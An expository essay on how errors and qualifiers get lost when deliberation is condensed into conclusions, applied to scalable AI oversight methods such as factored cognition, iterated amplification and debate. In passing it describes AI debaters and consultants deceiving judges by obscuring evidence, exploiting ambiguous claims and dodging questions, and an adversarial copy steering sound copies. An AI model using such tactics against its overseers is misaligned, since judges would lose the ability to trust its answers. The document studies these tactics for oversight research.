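# How errors spread when group deliberation is reduced to conclusions that others rely on

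## How a discussion becomes a conclusion that others use

In group deliberation, several people examine a question together, weigh the evidence and the objections, and settle on an answer. Most people who later use the answer took no part in the discussion, and act on an abstract, a citation, an executive summary or a verdict. Statisticians, economists, medical researchers and philosophers of science have studied what happens to a finding between the people who reach it and the people who use it. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers also study this problem, because under several proposals for supervising AI systems, a person would rely on a short answer based on far more reasoning than the person could read.

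Four operations turn a long discussion into a short conclusion. Decomposition splits a question into smaller questions that people can answer separately. Summary condenses a long answer into a short one. Transmission carries the short answer to someone new, who may repeat it. Aggregation combines several answers or findings into one conclusion. One page of a guideline can involve all four, but each tends to lose something different.

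### One finding on its way to the reader

In a hypothetical case, a health ministry asks twelve doctors and statisticians whether clinics should adopt a new drug against relapse in severe depression. One subgroup of the panel studies relapse and another studies side effects. Some patients left the main trial because the drug made them ill. The side-effects subgroup counts them as cases of nausea, while the relapse subgroup leaves them out because nobody knows whether they relapsed. Both subgroups have done their work properly, but nobody is responsible for checking how much the relapse figure would change if many of the missing patients had relapsed.

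Two members notice this when the panel meets to put the answers together. The other ten still accept the result. Of the patients who stayed in the trial, 22 of 120 on the drug relapsed, against 34 of 120 on a placebo. So the panel concludes, with low confidence and two dissents, that the drug reduced relapse among hospital patients over eight weeks. Three steps later the claim looks like this:

| Step | Wording | What has gone |
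|---|---|---|
| The panel's conclusion | The drug reduced relapse among hospital patients over eight weeks (low confidence, two of twelve dissenting) | |
| Summary: the abstract | The drug reduced relapse among hospital patients over eight weeks (low confidence) | The dissents and the reason for them |
| Transmission: a review article cites the abstract | The drug reduces relapse | The setting, the period and the confidence |
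| Aggregation: a guideline draws on five favourable reports | The drug prevents relapse | The size of the effect, and the fact that three of the five reports analysed the same 240 patients |

The details lost when a discussion becomes a conclusion are mostly qualifiers, which limit a claim by stating who it applies to, under what conditions, how confident the group was, and whether anyone disagreed.

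Small changes in wording can make a claim broader. "Reduced" describes what happened to 240 people in hospital, while "reduces" covers anyone who takes the drug, for as long as they take it. "Prevents" overstates the result even more, since 22 patients relapsed while taking the drug. Stating a finding more broadly than the evidence allows is called overgeneralization, and people can do it without bad faith. *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) recounts how this happened with the "4% rule", a standard piece of advice on how much retirees can safely withdraw from their savings. The rule began as a descriptive finding in a 1994 paper, whose author warned that his data were unrepresentative and dangerous to extrapolate from. He later expressed surprise at how quickly people dropped the caveats.

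When people retell a claim, the confidence attached to it seems to be lost faster than the claim itself. Graeber and colleagues measured this in online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Some participants listened to a one-minute economic forecast and then recorded a voice message passing it on. Their pay depended on how closely the message's effect on listeners' beliefs matched the original's. Other participants heard either the original or a retelling. The researchers varied whether the forecast predicted a rise or a fall and how reliable it sounded. Switching the direction shifted beliefs about the forecast by 1.37 standard deviations among people who heard the original and by 0.88 among those who heard a retelling, a loss of about 34%. Switching the reliability shifted beliefs about reliability by 1.18 standard deviations among people who heard the original and by only 0.12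 among those who heard a retelling, a loss of 91%.

When the experimenters asked them afterwards, the speakers recalled well how reliable the forecast had sounded, and they rated that information as no less important than the forecast's direction. It just did not come to mind while they were talking. An on-screen reminder to convey both removed the difference between the loss of information about reliability and the loss of information about direction. Speakers also made shaky forecasts sound firmer and solid ones shakier, so listeners treated them much alike. This would help the panel's doubtful drug and hurt a well-tested competitor.

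The 91% figure comes from people speaking from memory about a recording. It may not apply to written summaries, because someone writing an abstract has the full text to consult. But written summaries can lose qualifiers too. In 2002, the US intelligence agencies produced an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and a RAND retrospective that Graeber and colleagues quote concluded that it "contained several qualifiers that were dropped" in the executive summary.

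A "low confidence" rating warns readers that the panel might be wrong, but dissent can show them where to check. The two dissenters could have pointed them to the patients who left the trial. A summary that keeps the rating but cuts the minority's reasons therefore leaves out the more useful information.

The fact that reports share a dataset is the hardest loss to spot, because each report may contain no mistake of its own. The guideline group counted five favourable reports, but three of them rest on one trial, so a flaw in that trial counts three times. Mistakes that tend to occur together because their sources share a cause are called correlated errors, and readers are bad at allowing for them. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) report four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion from one primary source as in one from several independent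 sources. This held even immediately after participants had said that independent sources were more believable.

Specialists also count the same evidence more than once. Senn (2009), in *Overstating the evidence*, describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) on the safety of a class of drugs for chronic lung disease. It included one trial twice, once directly and once as part of another pooled analysis. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* (2026) cites a case in which covert duplicate publication led to a 23% overestimate of a treatment's benefit. Cochrane, an organization that sets standards for medical reviews, requires reviewers to collect all the reports of a study and count the study once.

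### When a loss is an error

Ward doctors don't have time to read the panel's minutes before prescribing, so some loss of detail is intended. The statistician R. A. Fisher made a similar point in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922). He wrote that the purpose of statistical methods is to reduce data, because a large body of data is usually "incapable of entering the mind". A few quantities must replace the data, and ideally they contain all the relevant information.

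The ideal is attainable for some questions. Fisher called a statistic sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds any information about the quantity of interest. Suppose that the patients within each arm of the drug trial all had the same chance of relapse, independently of one another. Then the four numbers 22, 120, 34 and 120 contain all the trial's information about the two relapse rates, and the other records can be discarded. But a doctor can't use those numbers to find out whether relapses bunch together after the sixth week. Fisher also noticed that what is relevant depends on the question. He observed that one school of statisticians treated the proportion of vaccinated people as relevant in tables comparing recovery from smallpox among vaccinated and unvaccinated patients, while others dismissed it.

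Leaving out a detail is an error when the person relying on the conclusion would decide differently on seeing it. This test is a better measure of harm than the amount of detail lost. Accounting guidance uses a similar test. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS Practice Statement 2 Making Materiality Judgements* treats information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of investors and lenders. The guidance accepts that company accounts "do not, and cannot, provide all the information" those people need. It also assumes a reader with reasonable knowledge who studies the accounts diligently. The test for summaries needs the same assumption, because a careless reader might change a decision on seeing one vivid anecdote from the panel's discussion, and cutting that anecdote would not be an error.

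Under this test, the same sentence can be fine for one reader and wrong for another. A hospital psychiatrist planning an eight-week course loses little by reading only that "the drug reduces relapse". A family doctor about to write a year's prescription for someone living at home might well decide against it if the sentence still included the words "hospital patients over eight weeks". *A Model of Scientific Communication* (Andrews and Shapiro, 2022) models an analyst who sends one report to readers with different beliefs and aims, who may therefore act on it differently. The IFRS Foundation handles this problem by focusing on needs that users share, so a company need not report its spending in a particular town if only one of twenty equal shareholders cares about it. That rule seems reasonable for shareholders but less so for patients, because the patient with unusual needs may be the one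 at most risk.

Philosophers of science discuss the same difficulty from the speaker's point of view. The argument from inductive risk holds that the worse the consequences of a mistake, the more evidence a scientist should have before making a claim. John (2015), in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, argues that this is best understood as a claim about what scientists owe the people they address, and that it does not apply to public communication. The panel knows what the ministry wants to decide but not who will read the guideline.

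### The same operations in the supervision of AI

When an AI system's work is too long or too difficult for a person to check directly, the person needs a way to make a short answer trustworthy. Researchers call the search for such methods scalable oversight. Five terms recur in arguments about it.

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem through many small tasks, where each worker sees little of the rest. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from a research organization, introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy can call on 100 more, two layers supply 10,100 helpers. Each answer passed back up is a summary for someone who has not seen the work behind it. In the drug case, a worker might receive the question "Did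 relapse fall in this trial?" and reply "yes". The reply is correct but omits that the trial studied hospital patients. That detail is passed on only if the worker volunteers it or if someone higher up, who has not read the trial, asks about it.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealized version, and its definition is deliberately recursive. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016) describes a man called Hugh who answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. The result is an endless tree of Hughs, each of whom splits his question, collects short answers from the level below, and combines them into one answer to pass up. Christiano offered this as the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", but acknowledged many problems with it. He did not know whether practical versions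 would be as capable as the AI underneath them, or whether they would keep reflecting the person's judgment. The tree also raises the problem of the shared dataset in another form, because if Hugh tends to drop qualifiers, so does every copy of him at every level.

Iterated amplification turns the tree into a way of training a model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a person takes a question and picks a subquestion, and the current model answers it. After several rounds, the person writes a final answer. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, so that the process can run many times without them. The main model then trains on pairs of questions and final answers, and the improved model answers the subquestions in the next iteration. One of the paper's examples is a comparison of two designs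 for a transit system, which splits into usefulness, cost and risks, each of which splits again. Combining the pieces takes value judgments about how to trade one off against another.

The summary leaves out a great deal, since the model never trains on the subquestions behind an answer. Christiano and colleagues expect it to reach its answers differently from the person. They tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a fixed program in place of the person. The model learned almost as well as one trained on the correct answers. The researchers note that these tests don't show whether people can break down real problems. The design kept one small qualifier, a question mark that the program could return when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive.

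*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems, with a less capable human as judge. Both systems see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's example of choosing a holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line down the tree of possible arguments instead of listing them all, and if both play well, that line is evidence about the whole tree.

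In a debate, the opponents thus do the decomposition by choosing which part to dispute, and the judge does the aggregation. A missing qualifier should be easy to catch, because if one debater asserts that the drug prevents relapse, the other can win by quoting "hospital patients over eight weeks". Transmission is less protected because, as Irving and colleagues note, the systems can state their answers without holding the debate once training is over. The user then sees a conclusion without an opponent's objections.

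Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges answered questions about short stories they could not read, relying on the experts' arguments and on brief quotations that revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. With human experts, judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued instead, accuracy did not differ between the two. In human consultancies, only the consultant chose what to pass on from the story, and Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the errors to consultants who deliberately obscured the relevant evidence.

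Consultancy can also make judges more confident in wrong answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after a debate or a consultancy. Among those who began with mainstream views and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and by 9.9% after debate. This matters outside the laboratory because, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

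### Where opinion divides

People disagree about whether structure can keep errors from reaching the final conclusion. Those who favour small steps with a check on each think it can, because a mistake is easier to spot in a small step, though more steps create more chances for error. Zhang and colleagues agree that smaller checks can be easier but warn that splitting the work introduces new sources of error. Advocates of debate rely on an opponent who has a reason to find the flaw. Others doubt that either method favours true claims, and point to networks of scientific citations in which persuasive claims have outlasted accurate ones. Another worry is that checking answers doesn't catch a question that nobody was assigned. This happened on the drug panel, where both subgroups answered their questions correctly but neither was assigned the question about the missing patients.

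## The case for small steps that are each checked

A person who can't judge a long argument can often judge any single line of it. Paul Christiano and the researchers at Ought based their case for small steps on this observation. If an answer rests only on steps that somebody can check, a wrong answer must contain a wrong step, and a checker who goes through every step has a chance of finding it. Some mistakes will get past the check, but if they are rare and unrelated, repeating each step a few times and comparing the results can remove most of them.

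In a 2018 presentation, Ought described how real people could replace the 15-minute helpers in its thought experiment. Only questions and answers pass between workers, though these can link to something longer, such as a novel. Workers are deliberately isolated and spend little time on the problem, so nobody builds up an understanding of it that others can't inspect. A bad result would then have to come through "a sequence of human-endorsed reasoning steps", which Ought considered a much better starting point but far from a guarantee. When Ought later asked people to judge single steps of arguments about film reviews, they caught some of the false claims.

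The alternative to checking each step is to judge a system by its results alone. Ought calls systems judged this way outcome-based, and contrasts them with process-based systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps directly. The difference matters most when nobody can tell whether a result is good. The health ministry in the drug example might need years to find out whether the guideline's advice was right, but a reviewer with the trial records could soon check whether the relapse figure includes the patients who left.

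### The factored cognition hypothesis

Informally, the factored cognition hypothesis is that people can do any thinking task by splitting it until each piece is small enough for one person. In a more exact version, someone decomposes a claim by listing smaller claims, plus the claim that these together imply the original. Anyone can then split each claim on the list in the same way, including the last. The result is a tree of claims, and the decomposition is good if a person can verify every claim at the bottom.

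The added claim about implication is easy to overlook. The drug panel's two subgroups each reported something true, but their findings together don't imply that the drug reduces relapse among everyone who starts taking it. A strict decomposition would have required someone to check that implication. Even then, the checker might not have learned from the relapse subgroup's short answer that its figure excluded some patients.

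Two hypotheses go by the same name. One is that the correct answer to every question has a good decomposition. The other is that workers who start with only the question, and who each see only their own part, will find a good decomposition and return the correct answer. HCH, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, needs the second, stronger hypothesis.

The proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers is easier to check than to find. If you multiply all the primes in any finite list and add one, the result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that is not on the list. A teenager can check each step, but most people who didn't know the proof would not think to multiply the primes and add one.

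There is good support for the claim that problems can be broken into small steps, at least if a computer could solve them. Ought pointed out that its question-and-answer trees can carry out any algorithm. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for language models that call themselves on smaller problems, every computable problem has a recursive decomposition, and that splitting the work this way can exponentially reduce the amount of text the model must attend to at once. But a worker who verifies one line of a long computation learns nothing about whether that computation was the right one to run. Ought wrote that if the method fails on some problem, the reason will be that it "can't come up with the program by composing short-term tasks".

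Ought's example of a hard case was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader would normally have solved many easier problems first and learned concepts along the way. Nobody can do that in 15 minutes, and programmers who took ten-minute turns in a relay experiment sometimes spent the whole turn reading. Ought proposed asking how to break the problem down. A worker first asks, "What approach should we take to this problem?", and then passes the reply to someone else to carry out. If the approaches are poor, a worker can ask how to look for better ones.

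Sceptics doubt that this is enough, because people improve their concepts over years and a tree of short tasks has no obvious way to do the same. One reply is that the tree could be very large. A binary tree with a hundred levels contains about 10³⁰ workers, and since each round of iterated amplification adds a level, a model could in principle approximate it after 99 rounds of training. A tree that large would have room to try many bad decompositions, but it would also contain many steps that could go wrong.

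### How errors add up over twenty steps

Suppose an answer depends on twenty steps, each right 95% of the time, and mistakes in different steps are independent. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Sometimes two mistakes cancel out and the answer is right anyway. If each step just passes along a yes or a no, and flips it 5% of the time, the final message is correct about 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

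Three workers could instead attempt each step separately, with the majority answer accepted. If each errs with probability *e*, the majority is wrong when exactly two err (probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*)) or all three do (probability *e*³), for a total of 3*e*² − 2*e*³. At an error rate of 5%, the majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 86% of the time. This requires sixty attempts instead of twenty.

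This calculation depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that all three copies fail together 1% of the time, perhaps because they misread the same ambiguous word, and that the rest of the time each fails separately with probability 4%. A single copy still errs about 5% of the time. But the majority now errs about 1.5% of the time, and the chain succeeds only about 74% of the time. More copies help less and less:

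| Attempts at each step | Chain succeeds if all errors are independent | Chain succeeds if 1% of errors are shared by all copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 86% | 74% |
| 5 | 98% | 81% |
| No limit | 100% | 82% |

Testing the copies one at a time would show about 95% accuracy in both columns and would not reveal the difference.

A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) describes the limit in general. Let *S* stand for everything the voters have in common, such as their training or the wording of the question, and let *p*(*S*) be each voter's chance of being right given *S*. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that *p*(*S*) is below one half. Extra voters can make up for a shared weakness that leaves everyone a little less reliable, but not for one that makes most voters wrong. In the table, this second kind of weakness keeps the majority's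 error from falling below 1% per step.

Language models often make the same mistakes, so a majority vote can fail to correct them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

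Asking one model repeatedly has limits too. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) drew 16 responses from each of three models on 150 questions. The majority answer was right 78.4% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the right answer appeared among the responses in only 43% of cases, so choosing among the responses differently could not have fixed most of these failures.

Both benchmarks use whole questions, while Christiano's argument concerns much smaller steps, which may leave less room for a shared misconception. But even rare shared failures can matter. In the calculation for the twenty-step chain, shared failures in one step out of a hundred were enough to lower the chain's accuracy by twelve percentage points.

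### When the vote itself goes wrong

So far the workers have made mistakes but the vote has not. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*, which asked how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. One of his parts is a majority organ, a component that takes three inputs and outputs whatever most of them are. It misfires with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

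ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

In the formula, the output is wrong if most of the inputs are wrong and the organ works, or if most are right and the organ misfires. The output can't be more reliable than the organ, so if the organ misfires 1% of the time, the output will be wrong at least 1% of the time, however accurate the inputs are. If each vote in the twenty-step chain misfires 1% of the time and errors are independent, the chain's chance of success falls from 86% to about 71%.

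Von Neumann then considered layers of votes in which the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. With organs that misfire 8% of the time, the error settles at about 10%, provided that it started below one half. He found this level by setting the output error equal to the input error, η, and solving for η. One solution is one half. The others are ½(1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))), where ε is the organ's misfire rate, and they are real and different from one half only if ε is below one in six. If ε is higher, every vote is less reliable than its inputs, and each added layer brings the result closer to a coin toss.

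One in six is a limit in the most favourable case. A machine must also compute between votes, and von Neumann's full construction worked only if each organ misfired less than 0.73% of the time. Each extra layer also roughly tripled the number of organs, so twenty layers would take about 3.5 billion. He called this impractical and went on to a design that carries each message on a bundle of many lines. Hajek and Weller proved in 1991 that one in six is exactly the threshold for formulas with three-input components, where a formula is a circuit in which each output feeds only one other component. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the proof to any odd number of inputs. With five inputs, the threshold rises to about 23%.

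A vote is more likely to go wrong on paragraphs about a drug trial than on arithmetic, because deciding whether three paragraphs give the same answer takes judgment, while counting three identical numbers is trivial. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well 18 language models could decide whether a piece of work met one specific requirement, which is about as small as a check can be. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to met and unmet requirements. The highest model scores were 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on records of AI systems writing software, which were about seven times as long. Human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5%, respectively.

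On the software records, only five of the 18 models made errors less than one time in six. The comparison with von Neumann's threshold is loose, because these models were checking work, not counting votes, and their mistakes were probably not independent. Still, the result suggests that a small check can be hard when the evidence is scattered through a long record.

### Reliability amplification

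Christiano recognized early that his method for making a weak system more capable would also make it less reliable. If an answer draws on ten calls to a system that fails 1% of the time, at least one call fails in nearly 10% of answers, and each further round of training can multiply the problem. In 2016 he proposed a countermeasure, reliability amplification. He had in mind failures worse than arithmetic mistakes, imagining a system that behaves as its designers intend with probability 1 − ε and as an adversary with probability ε.

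His procedure draws three copies of the system, lets them talk for a while, and asks each to propose an action. Each copy then approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most approvals. If all three copies are good, the action should be good. Two bad copies could win, but if failures are independent, the chance of drawing two is only about 3ε². In the remaining case, with one bad copy and two good ones, the procedure helps if the good copies can recognize a good proposal, or each other, better than chance.

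The procedure includes discussion because a simple vote needs a single correct answer for the sound copies to agree on. Suppose there are 99 good ways to word a guideline and one harmful way, and each copy picks one at random. If the sound copies can't agree on a wording, the harmful version may look no different from the others, and no procedure can reduce the error below 1%. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar problem in medical diagnosis. If answers were spread evenly across more than a hundred possible diseases, 20 voters would reach a majority only about one time in a thousand.

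Agreement is harder still when the copies need a plan, because three sound copies may each have a different strategy in mind. If they adopt one copy's opening move and that copy later fails, the other two can't continue. Christiano's answer was that the copies must work out a shared plan, including the reasons behind it, so that any of them could carry it on. He also assumed that the copies have roughly equal abilities. A bad copy that was much cleverer than the others could steer them towards whichever of their proposals had a flaw too subtle for them to see. Arguing also takes time away from working on the problem.

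So increasing reliability reduces capability, and the two procedures have to alternate at a favourable rate. Suppose a round of capability amplification makes failures ten times as common and a round of reliability amplification makes them a hundred times rarer. One reliability round then offsets the increase in failures from two capability rounds, and the scheme makes net progress if that round removes less capability than the other two add. Christiano thought a favourable rate "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". Without one, he wrote, cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach.

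The main objection is that all this assumes a small chance of failure on every question. On a question where the system usually fails, polling more copies makes failure more likely. If each worker is wrong 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, in general, as the number of votes grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong.

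An average error rate can hide this. If nineteen steps in the same twenty-step chain err 2% of the time and one errs 60% of the time, the average error is still about 5%. With one attempt at each step, the chain succeeds 27% of the time. Three attempts raise that to 34%, but five give only 32%, and with enough attempts it falls towards zero because the vote at the hard step becomes almost certain to give the wrong answer.

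*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this pattern in two small language models on 198 difficult science problems. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other, but it lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for the first model and 66% for the second. The averages rose because the gains, though fewer, were larger than the losses.

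Christiano treated inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. Small steps are part of the intended solution, since a worker who sees only short, simple questions may never meet one that reliably misleads them. This seems a reasonable hope for deliberate manipulation, which usually needs a longer input, but it's less convincing for ordinary ignorance. The question "Did relapse fall in this trial?" is short, and every copy of a worker who has never heard of missing data will get it wrong in the same way.

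### What experiments with language models show

In 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether small steps make a model's reasoning easier to trust (*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*). They wanted faithful reasoning, in which the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. Checking plausible steps is pointless if the model's answer doesn't depend on them.

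The researchers, almost all at Anthropic, gave one of the company's models 1,200 multiple-choice questions and compared three ways of answering. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in a single text. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes and answers subquestions, also in a single text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question, and then combines the answers. One question was whether the cartoon dog Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model had to work out separately what kind of animal Scooby Doo is, how big Great Danes are and how big a pouch is.

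| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Final answers that change after the researchers plant a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

Factored decomposition lowered accuracy by about four percentage points in ordinary conditions, but it was the most accurate of the three methods when the user pushed a wrong answer. The separate contexts seem to explain this, because subquestions in a single text gave no such protection. A worker asked only for the size of a pouch isn't shown which answer the user favors. In another test, where the correct answer to every worked example was "A", the three methods did about equally well.

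When mistakes were planted in the reasoning, chain-of-thought answers rarely changed, which suggests that they depended little on that reasoning. Factored answers changed much more often, so a person checking the steps would be checking something that affected the answer, but a mistake the checker missed would do more damage. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that the model sometimes wrote subquestions nobody could answer without more context, then repeated them unchanged. They tested only one model, which newer models have long since surpassed, on four sets of questions.

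Newer models can also ignore their written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 of them on judging sentiment and on school mathematics. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, a single written step was necessary to the answer less than 18% of the time. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason relied on their steps more.

Newer evidence also favours separate contexts. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) took tasks that a model had solved three times out of three and put several into one prompt. Accuracy fell on every set of tasks except two that needed little reasoning, and running out of space did not explain the drop. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) argues that isolation helps models handle unfamiliar kinds of problem, because a model that sees the entire sequence can learn a shortcut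 that fails elsewhere. That would fit the earlier result about suggested answers.

Even a correct plan can't supply knowledge that the models carrying it out lack. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) gave models a fixed, correct decomposition of each question. This helped when a model had the relevant facts but had not combined them. In other cases, a model answered correctly when asked directly but failed on the steps, perhaps because its direct answer came from a shortcut.

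Isolation can lower accuracy by far more than four points. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, gave mathematics problems to 21 openly available models in pipelines of three or four stages. Each stage saw only what the previous stage had written in one version, and could also see the original problem in the other. The largest gap was 40.5 percentage points, for a model that solved 15.0% of problems without the original in view and 55.5% with it. The same model solved 79.5% when it answered in one go. A newer model that solved 86.5% in one go still lost 37 points when its later stages couldn't see the problem. These were fairly small models, so the figures may not carry over to the strongest ones.

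Much of the loss came from what one stage passed to the next. Stages that listed "the numerical quantities given" tended to leave out how the quantities were related. When Bu and colleagues told that stage to also keep "every relationship stated between them", one model's loss fell from 36.5 points to 7. Showing the original problem again also helped if the stage after the loss received it. On one of the two problem sets, all seven models tested did worse when the stage before the loss received it than with no intervention.

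This repair has a drawback for factored cognition, because a worker who sees the original question again also sees whatever was misleading in it, including any wrong answer the user suggested. The mathematics problems contained no such suggestions, so we can't tell from those results how much of the protection that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found would remain.

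## The case for letting an opponent find the error

In factored cognition, a worker who sees one piece of a problem can't tell whether that piece is the one that matters. In debate, an opponent who has seen the whole argument looks for the piece that matters, and wins by showing that the argument fails. The judge has to understand only the step the opponent attacks. On the drug panel, an opponent who stood to gain from overturning the conclusion would have had a reason to ask about the patients who left the trial.

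Irving and colleagues see an advantage for debate over iterated amplification, in which a person has to think of the right subquestions. A debater might be much better than any person at choosing what to ask. In their holiday example, amplification would have to compare destinations in pairs and then compare the winners, so the tree of comparisons gets deeper as the list of destinations gets longer. A debate needs only two moves, because one side names a place and the other names a better one if it can.

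### One path instead of 10,000

A claim might depend on ten subclaims, each of which depends on ten more, and so on down four levels. That makes 10,000 claims at the bottom level, each simple enough for a person to check. At a minute each, checking them all would take about 167 hours. In a debate, the opponent picks one of the ten subclaims to dispute at each level. After four choices, a single bottom-level claim is in dispute, and the judge decides that one.

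This works because, if the ten subclaims together imply the top claim, the top claim can be false only if at least one subclaim is false. The same holds at every level below, so an opponent who always picks a false subclaim will reach a false claim at the bottom of the tree. If the top claim is true and its defender has been honest throughout, no path leads to a false claim. Checking a single path can therefore stand in for checking the whole tree, but only if the opponent is good at choosing the path.

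Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a count of the prime numbers below a very large limit. One debater, Alice, gives the total for the whole range and for its lower half. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and her opponent, Bob, says which. She then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. For a range of a billion numbers this takes about 30 rounds, and the judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime. The same method works on a long chain of steps. Alice gives the result at the halfway point and Bob says which half contains the mistake, so five choices are enough to find one bad step among twenty.

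Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they require, suggests how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can answer. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If someone proposes a solution, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are quick to check. Each further reply lets the judge answer harder questions. Irving and colleagues prove that, with enough turns and perfect play by both debaters, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The class includes working out who would win a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A novice can't find the best move but can check that two experts follow the rules and can count the score at the end. The result is only an analogy for real debates, since the proof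 assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Two rules keep a debate to a single line of argument. First, a debater can win by exposing one flaw, however many good points the other side has made. Human debating competitions, by contrast, penalize a team that leaves any point unanswered. Second, a debater who attacks a long proof has to name the *first* mistake. Someone who says that the first error is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 has accepted everything before it, and can't blame an earlier lemma if the attack fails.

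The first rule works poorly for arguments that add up many weak pieces of evidence, because showing that one piece is weak does not refute the argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. One side could also summarize all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues are confident that this works when the considerations simply add up, but not that it works in general.

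### Pinning a debater down

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried the game with people as the debaters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which people who understood a physics puzzle argued about it in front of judges who did not. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. In every debate, one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

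Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when able judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. The team therefore imposed a structure. In each round, both sides make a few short claims and object to each other's, and the next round is limited to one of those objections. Whoever wins the last and narrowest round wins the debate.

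Narrow rounds led debaters to use a different trick. A debater can make a claim with two meanings, one that is true and one that supports the conclusion, and use whichever is safer at the time. Suppose Alice says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She splits her claim into three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the second part, she says that "between" includes 5. If he objects that she has then counted 5 twice, she says that "between" excludes it.

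Bob could expose this with one question, but ambiguities in physics were harder to explain in the 250 characters allowed. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. If "its displacement" means the water displaced by the ice alone, it does increase, but the water need not spill. If it also includes the water displaced by the trapped air, an increase would make the water spill, but the total does not increase.

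The remedy was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was attacked afterward, so it can't tailor its answer. Bob asks the copy whether the iceberg's displacement includes the air. If the answer is no, he attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it is yes, he attacks the claim that displacement increases. He can ask the question several times and show the judge any contradiction between the answers.

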